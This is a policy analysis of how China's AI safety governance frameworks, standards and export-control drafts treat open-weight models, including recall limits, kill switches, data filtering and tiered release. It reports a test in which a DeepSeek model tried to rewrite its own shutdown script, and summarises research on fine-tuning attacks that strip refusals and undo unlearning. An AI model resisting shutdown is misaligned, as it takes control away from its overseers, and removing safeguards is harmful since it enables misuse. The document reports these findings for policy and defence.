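| Safeguard | Where it appears | Who must act | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit services and remove features open to abuse | 1.0, 4.2.2(a) | Operator | None on copies that others run |
| Trace end use | 1.0, 4.2.2(b) | Operator, or a seller who knows the customers | Very little |
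| Return to an earlier version | 1.0, 6.1(f); 2.0, during development | Whoever runs the copy | Users can go back, but the developer cannot make them |
| End service after misuse | 1.0, 6.2(i) | Service provider | Closes an account, but the customer can download the model |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control | 2.0 | Operator | Stops one installation |
| Exclude sensitive weapons data | 1.0, 4.1.2(c); 2.0 | Developer, before release | Carries over to every copy |
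| Test the model | 1.0, 6.1(g) and (h); 2.0, assessment of inherited flaws | Developer, before release; later builders | Can prevent a release, but not reverse one |
| Share information about vulnerabilities | 1.0, 5.7; 2.0, shared risk databases | Anyone who finds a flaw, then each user | Helps users who act on it |

Suppose a company sells a homework assistant. Under 4.2.2(a), it can block questions about explosives and switch off web search. If it publishes the weights, those restrictions won't apply to copies that other people run, because they are part of the company's service. The company could also train the model to refuse questions about explosives, but fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

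An operator's control over a model does not guarantee safety. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies and civil-society groups, says in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) that providers of closed models can monitor and moderate use more directly, but that customers can still misuse these models and can sometimes fine-tune them to bypass the safety measures. The operator's advantage is that it can respond when this happens.

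Rollback is meant for an update that goes wrong, and open models suit this purpose well because nobody can take the old weights away from a user who has kept them. But if the update is the safer model, anyone who dislikes its new restrictions can keep using the old one. Neither version of the framework seems to address this drawback.

According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 suggests circuit breakers and one-click control for "extreme situations" where people may lose control of an AI system. Geopolitechs calls such measures kill switches. A circuit breaker presumably stops a system automatically when it crosses some limit, while one-click control lets a person stop it immediately. Researchers also use "circuit breakers" for a training method that interrupts harmful answers inside the model, but the pairing with one-click control suggests a switch here. A hospital running an open model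 could install both, but they would stop only the hospital's copy.

Even that copy may interfere with its own shutdown. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters switched on. Someone who downloads the weights does not get the provider's filters. This is a good reason to put the kill switch somewhere the model cannot reach, such as the power supply or a separate machine, though it does not show that kill switches fail in general.

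A kill switch cannot recall published weights, but it would be unfair to criticise the drafters for this because they proposed it to address loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The more serious gap is in misuse, because the person with access to the switch is the one doing the harm.

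### Testing before release

Testing is useful for an open model mainly if a bad result can stop the release. In version 1.0, TC260 asked developers to test regularly, with clear objectives and varied data, and to propose improvements in their reports. It did not advise them to withhold a model that failed.

A company that releases a model's weights needs to know what the model can do after somebody has removed its safeguards, whereas a company that only sells access can test its model with the filters on, as customers will use it. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers attack their own weights before release, through malicious fine-tuning and other modifications. They cite evidence that removing the safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models, so tests with the safeguards on may be most misleading for the largest ones.

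Two Chinese developers have begun to treat publishing a model's weights as a separate decision from hosting it online. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026, as ChinaTechNews describes it, requires a separate approval for each. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model that people can already download and with leading closed models. This should help it estimate how much danger the release would add, though the comparison becomes easier to pass whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model.

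Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as good practice, but several of them work for Z.ai.

CFG wants tiered release, with the degree of openness depending on demonstrated safety and context. Transformer's article on open weights suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Developers would then know who had copies and could ask for them back. But LLaMA's leak shows how quickly one recipient can defeat such an arrangement by sharing the weights.

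### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Researchers have had the most success with keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

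This is good evidence for excluding weapons data, as both versions of the framework recommend, but it has clear limits. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so filtering does not solve the document-retrieval problem that version 2.0 raises. The models were also about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has established which training texts produce which abilities, so it is hard to know what to remove. Filtering is probably harder for hacking than for biology, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge.

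Safeguards added after the main training have been less reliable. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model and adjusted its weights to make the attack fail. In their own tests, the safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, re-examined this defence and a similar one and found that small changes to the attack could break defences that had looked durable.

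"Unlearning" methods are meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, but often they only hide it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods. They also report that an attacker who wants to undo a model's refusals does not need to collect harmful examples, because the model can generate them. According to their summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tamper-resistant training as promising but difficult to make robust.

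Other researchers are trying to confine certain abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could leave out of the public release, but so far they have done this only at small scale. If a model could run only after an authorised decryption step, its developer might also be able to refuse further use after download, which would work something like a recall. Nobody has demonstrated this for a model near the frontier, and the system would have to prevent users from saving a decrypted copy. It would also remove much of what makes an open model attractive, including the assurance that no company or government can switch it off.

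### An invented example of a late repair

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer finds a flaw in a model after publishing its weights and releases a repaired version. People have already made 1,000 derivatives of the original, of which 800 inherited the flaw. The makers of 240 of those adopt the repair.

The number still exposed is the number of derivatives, multiplied by the share that inherited the flaw and the share of those that did not adopt the repair:

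1,000 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.30) = 560

Of the 800 flawed derivatives, 240 are now safe and 560 are still exposed. If better information sharing doubled adoption to 60%, 320 would still be exposed. If adoption stayed at 30% but a test had a 50% chance of finding the flaw before release, the expected number exposed would be 280. In this example, a fairly unreliable test before release reduces exposure slightly more than doubling the response to a warning after release.

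The count gives every derivative equal weight, but a few popular ones may have nearly all the users. If their makers install the repair, most people could be safe even with 560 flawed derivatives left. A single neglected derivative could also put many people at risk if it runs in hundreds of clinics.

### What regulators and outsiders can still do

Most people use a company's AI service, rent computers from a cloud provider or download models from a well-known platform, and governments can regulate all of these. This is the best argument against focusing on whether published weights can be recalled. China's binding rules and the 2025 standard from SAMR and SAC already cover companies that offer generative AI to the public. A regulator could also require these companies to install known fixes, whether they built the model or downloaded it.

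The EU's new product liability directive is another example. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity but covers open-weight models in commercial products. Cloud providers, platform hosts and companies selling fine-tuning could therefore be liable for harm from inadequate safeguards. The directive applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so its effect on open models is still a prediction.

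In the invented example, suppose 400 of the 800 flawed derivatives run in regulated services, and a new rule makes all 400 adopt the repair. If adoption among the others stays at 30%, 280 derivatives are still exposed, half as many as before. The benefit is greater if the regulated services also have most of the users.

Cloud providers can also help prevent misuse of the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a criminal may need to rent machines from a company that can check identities and close accounts. But these checks do not cover people who run smaller models on their own machines.

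Platforms can remove dangerous models and publish warnings. Tse and colleagues consider platforms a natural place for access controls, but report that people often re-upload derivatives without the original model's restrictions on use. Chinese regulators also have much more influence over ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, than over Hugging Face, an American company, and a model removed from one can remain on the other.

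Openness can also help people find and repair flaws. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that publishing software and letting communities find the bugs makes it more resilient than closed development does. The comparison is only partly convincing for models, because weights have no faulty line of code to find and correct. Still, outsiders with the weights can examine a model's internal workings and try to retrain it.

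In February 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on which it had followed Chinese censorship, and published the result as R1 1776. Chinese regulators are unlikely to consider this a repair, but it shows that another company can change an unwanted behaviour without the original developer's help. The change only reached users of the original R1 who chose to switch to the new version.

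## September 2025 to December 2026: new standards and version 3.0

Version 2.0 recommended stronger assessment of the flaws that open-source models pass on. A year later, an official whose agency helped write version 3.0 said China still needed regular testing for backdoors in open-source components. Version 3.0 explains more precisely why open models are hard to secure, and it lists prohibited acts for people who download them. In December 2026, it was still unsettled whether the government would also limit what developers may publish.

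### Standards work after version 2.0

In late September 2025 TC260 called for organisations to help draft a standard on classifying and grading AI risks. Such a standard could help a hospital grade the risks of a tool built on an open model, but grading would not reveal a backdoor in the model.

China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law that autumn and added provisions on AI. Concordia AI read the revision as a policy signal that created no new binding duties for AI developers. It also saw the revision as part of a wider strategy of adding AI to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. This approach left most of the technical detail to standards bodies.

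In January 2026 TC260 released for comment a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications. Its subtitle, "General Principles" (总则), suggests that more specific parts may follow. The drafters include two large state banks and data centres belonging to the health, education and emergency authorities, along with Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. Many of them use AI more than they publish it, so they could inherit flaws from other organisations' models. Their involvement also fits version 2.0's request that each sector adapt the grading system.

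By spring 2026, TC260 had a working group for AI safety standards, WG9. According to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended its second plenary meeting of the year, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, and discussed 16 proposed national standards. That is a lot for one meeting, given that the committee's whole plan of January 2025 covered 24 existing and future standards.

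Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities had also started to build a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing the safety of large models. Chen mentions data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) among the concerns behind it, neither of which is specifically about flaws that a model inherits.

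The best evidence on whether any of this produced a test for such flaws is a statement by Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, which helped to draft both the January guide and version 3.0. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report carried by 央广网, Wang said that China urgently needed to add regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. "Components" often means software libraries, so Wang may not have been thinking of model weights. But backdoors in libraries are an older and better understood problem, so if regular tests for those were missing, tests for backdoors in weights were probably no further along.

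Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also worked on version 3.0, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This at least divides up the work, unlike the 2025 sentence on inherited flaws. Li did not say what result should count as a failure.

### Open-source models in version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week. The official announcement, reprinted in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the academy and the CAC's data centre among the bodies that prepared the new version. It does not name CNCERT/CC, which led the drafting of version 2.0, but it also mentions research institutes and companies without naming them.

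The official reasons for the revision had changed. In 2025 the preface cited the open release of small, efficient models. The preface to version 3.0 does not mention open source. It cites progress in long tasks, memory and reasoning, the spread of AI agents, automated cyberattacks, and signs that models are starting to improve themselves. Agents also have a nine-page appendix in the Chinese edition, three times as long as the one on grading risks. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar CCTV News interviewed, also said that the attention to agents distinguishes the new version.

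TC260 gives open models less space than before but is more exact about them. In clause 2.1.1(b), on unreliable safety mechanisms, it first says that any model with inadequate safety training does not properly absorb the rules. It then lists the weaknesses of closed and open models separately.

The developer of a closed model designs its safety mechanism alone. Its rules are therefore opaque and hard for outsiders to audit, users cannot adjust them, and the mechanism may misjudge the context in which someone is using the model. With an open model, people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanism, and nobody can update or repair every copy.

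It is hard to read this clause as a preference for closed models. The passages that Sheehan and Singer quote from version 2.0 contain warnings about open models but no matching complaint about closed ones.

Version 2.0 warned that criminals could train malicious models. Clause 2.1.1(b) identifies the weakness that makes this possible. TC260 put that weakness among the inherent risks, so the clause also covers a company that weakens a model's refusals by accident. In a separate clause on cyberattacks, 2.2.3(a), TC260 warns that attackers can now direct complex operations in ordinary language and could even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. That clause is about AI in general, not open models specifically.

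**Defect propagation.** The inherent risks have no separate entry for flaws that pass from a foundation model to its derivatives. TC260 had classed this as an application risk in 2024, so the missing entry does not show that it dropped the subject. Some of the inherent-risk entries describe how such a flaw could start or spread. Under 2.1.1(c), attackers may alter a model's weights directly or plant a backdoor. Under 2.1.3(g), errors and biases can accumulate and grow if a developer adds synthetic (computer-generated) data to the training set without screening it. Such data often comes from another model, so a mistake could pass between models this way during distillation, whether the first model is open or closed.

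Clause 2.1.4(b) covers defects and backdoors in components. TC260 lists development frameworks, software libraries, protocols and the plug-ins that agents use, but not foundation models. The list of supply-chain components in version 1.0 also left out foundation models.

TC260 wrote that open models cannot receive "global" updates or repairs (无法实现全局更新修复). A developer who cannot send a repair to every copy also cannot disable every copy, though the clause does not mention recalling a dangerous model from people who want to keep it.

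CCTV News reported that version 3.0 strengthens management of open-source and supply-chain security and sets out prohibited acts for downloading and using open models. Version 3.0 also recommends the clearer rules on risk disclosure and security obligations that Tse and colleagues mention. Sheehan and Singer reported no such rules in version 2.0.

A list of prohibited acts in a voluntary framework may help a platform such as ModelScope write its terms of use, or help a regulator show that a company should have known better, but it will not stop a criminal. Risk disclosure is probably the more valuable addition, because everyone who builds on the model can use the information.

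| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Open-source models make it easier to train malicious ones | People may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanism |
| Defect propagation | Flaws in open-source models spread to models built on them | No separate entry among the inherent risks; errors can grow through synthetic data |
| Recall | No statement that analysts have reported | Nobody can update or repair every copy |
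| Safeguards | Strengthen the assessment of passed-on flaws | Rules on disclosure, prohibited uses and security obligations |

The list of risks still includes the original reason for supporting open source. In 2.1.4(c), TC260 again accuses certain countries of maliciously cutting off the AI supply chain. Version 1.0 listed chips, software and tools as things China might lose, and version 3.0 adds services. Three months earlier, the US Commerce Department had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). It is unclear whether TC260 had this in mind.

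DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 shows how a developer might respond to clause 2.1.1(b). Before it publishes any weights, DeepSeek will test the model with the safety filters on its servers switched off. With each release, it will also publish a list of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing the model. The policy may not be a response to version 3.0, because ChinaTechNews connects its red lines with the voluntary framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and does not mention TC260. The test is also narrower than the clause, because switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

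### Xi's speech of July 2026

President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 and called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Writing in Tech Policy Press, Graham Webster, a Stanford University researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, disputed some listeners' conclusion that China had committed itself to open models whatever the risk. Openness was part of the first of four views on AI that Xi offered, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control.

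Webster adds that the phrase "open source and openness" already appeared in the 2017 national AI plan, before anyone was publishing large language models. It originally meant sharing technology in general. It now refers to open weights too, but its use in a speech does not necessarily mean there is a new policy on them.

Version 3.0 came out two months later and took its guiding principle from the second view. The preface commits the framework to strengthening risk awareness and ensuring that AI is safe and controllable (强化风险意识、确保安全可控). But the framework does not put security ahead of growth, since its opening section also makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

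China had practical reasons to keep publishing models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, Cheung and Wang (2026) report that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. If Chinese companies publish their weights, developers elsewhere can help improve the models, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. China also uses open models in its diplomacy. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Cheung and Wang describe as a way for China to give developing countries access to its models.

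Security is also a reason for openness. A Chinese bank or ministry that has a model's weights can run it offline on confidential data, and no supplier can switch it off. At an event in May, Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, but also raised the concern that nobody can recall weights or track modified copies.

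### Tiered governance

On 7 July, ten days before Xi spoke, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models. RANE's summary says these might cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. The officials also considered making the theft or leaking of Chinese AI technology an offence under the National Security Law and restricting funding for AI start-ups. Cheung and Wang say the officials were from the Ministry of Commerce and identify the companies as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the options went as far as barring public release. All three accounts rely on the same Reuters report, so they do not confirm one another.

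"Tiered governance" (分级管理) is a proposal for deciding which models would face limits. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented the most detailed version in May, at a round table held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would file it with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
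- Developers would generally not open-source core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within a strictly controlled group.

The scholar Huang Li has proposed a more direct approach, a "negative list" of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Either scheme would apply to the release itself, whereas TC260's grades depend largely on how a model is used.

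Cheung and Wang's evidence does not fully support their claim that Beijing "is converging" on tiered governance. Chen and Huang are academics, and a court's round table does not set AI policy. Zhou Hui, another supporter, led the drafting of a model AI law, but as independent research and not at the legislature's request. The best evidence is probably that Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea to a general audience by late July. Cheung and Wang acknowledge in their conclusion that the system is still under discussion and has not reached legislation.

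DeepSeek has meanwhile adopted its own tiers, based on how each model compares with others in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that is weaker than the best open model in an area goes through the standard procedure. For a model that matches or beats the best open one, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without guardrails and get approval from an ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek may publish it only after showing that it stays below critical thresholds by a safety margin. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek makes these decisions by expert judgement, without fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analyses.

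### The export-control draft of October 2026

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft on 16 October that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 related to AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. Analysts told Global Times that companies could still export the restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

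The proposed bans include the core technologies of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data, and of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. A general chatbot trained on public web pages does not seem to fall into either category.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the proposals also cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's own servers. A Chinese company could let a Brazilian bank use a model with restricted technology over the internet, but the controls would apply if the company installed the model on the bank's computers in São Paulo.

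A developer who posts weights on Hugging Face has not installed anything abroad, but anyone in Brazil can then install the model. Neither report explains how the ministries would treat this, and TC260 left a similar question open in 2024. If publication counts as deployment, the draft gives developers of restricted technology a reason to withhold their weights and sell access instead.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described the controls in a 29 October headline as "not the end of open weight". The narrow description of the bans supports that view, as does the ministry's account in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), which presents the revision as routine and not directed at any country. A ministry would probably describe it that way anyway, so the scope of the final text will be better evidence than the announcement.

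### Whether China will restrict open weights

Analysts who expect limits mostly base their case on what the models can do. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that a regulatory shift might be imminent because models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were quickly catching up with the world's best. CNAS argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile, since each release near the frontier spreads abilities that Beijing cannot control afterwards. It also doubts that tiers would solve the problem. Without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, a regulator may put a model in the wrong tier, and the misclassified model would spread around the world.

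Webster argues that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. His main evidence is that officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and did not, so they presumably did not consider the risk unacceptable. He does not claim that China will keep its models open, but he expects officials to step in only when risks they cannot reduce outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits.

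He then considers what might change their minds, drawing on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. Political dissent is an unlikely trigger, because a dissident with an uncensored model would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users post. Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger, but Chinese networks were already vulnerable to foreign governments, and a criminal would need skill and computing power as well as a better model. A demonstration that AI can help create a new pathogen might also alarm leaders, although they could respond by requiring developers to filter training data instead of banning the publication of models. If American models are about six months ahead, the Americans will probably encounter new dangers first, and Chinese leaders may think they have time to react.

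The last argument depends on how large the gap is, and the evidence conflicts. RANE describes GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Webster cites an analysis by the American and British governments that found recent Chinese models significantly behind the best American ones in offensive cyber abilities. Both could be right, since finding a vulnerability is only one part of an attack. The governments' analysis also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

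A government that has not acted may simply be slow, which weakens Webster's case. He also does not discuss the Commerce Ministry's meetings, the best evidence that officials were considering limits. But Moonshot published Kimi K3's full weights on 27 July, almost three weeks after Reuters reported those meetings. If officials had already decided to stop frontier releases, this would have been an obvious one to stop.

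Events after Webster wrote in August fit his view slightly better than they fit a general crackdown. In version 3.0, TC260 criticised both open and closed models and recommended rules for using open ones. The October draft targets particular technologies and would restrict more of them than it would ban. But Chen Bing's middle tier includes export controls on advanced technology, so the draft could be the first part of a tiered system. The two views are partly compatible, since Webster says that Beijing has not settled where to draw the line and Cheung and Wang describe the kind of line it may draw. A compulsory security assessment before publication would be much stronger evidence for Cheung and Wang's view than anything the government had issued by early December.

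Company decisions will make the policy harder to infer. Alibaba released the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, a choice Webster attributes mainly to its cloud business, then resumed publishing the weights of its largest models with Qwen 3.8. An observer who had attributed the API-only release to government pressure would have had to explain why Alibaba resumed publishing weights.
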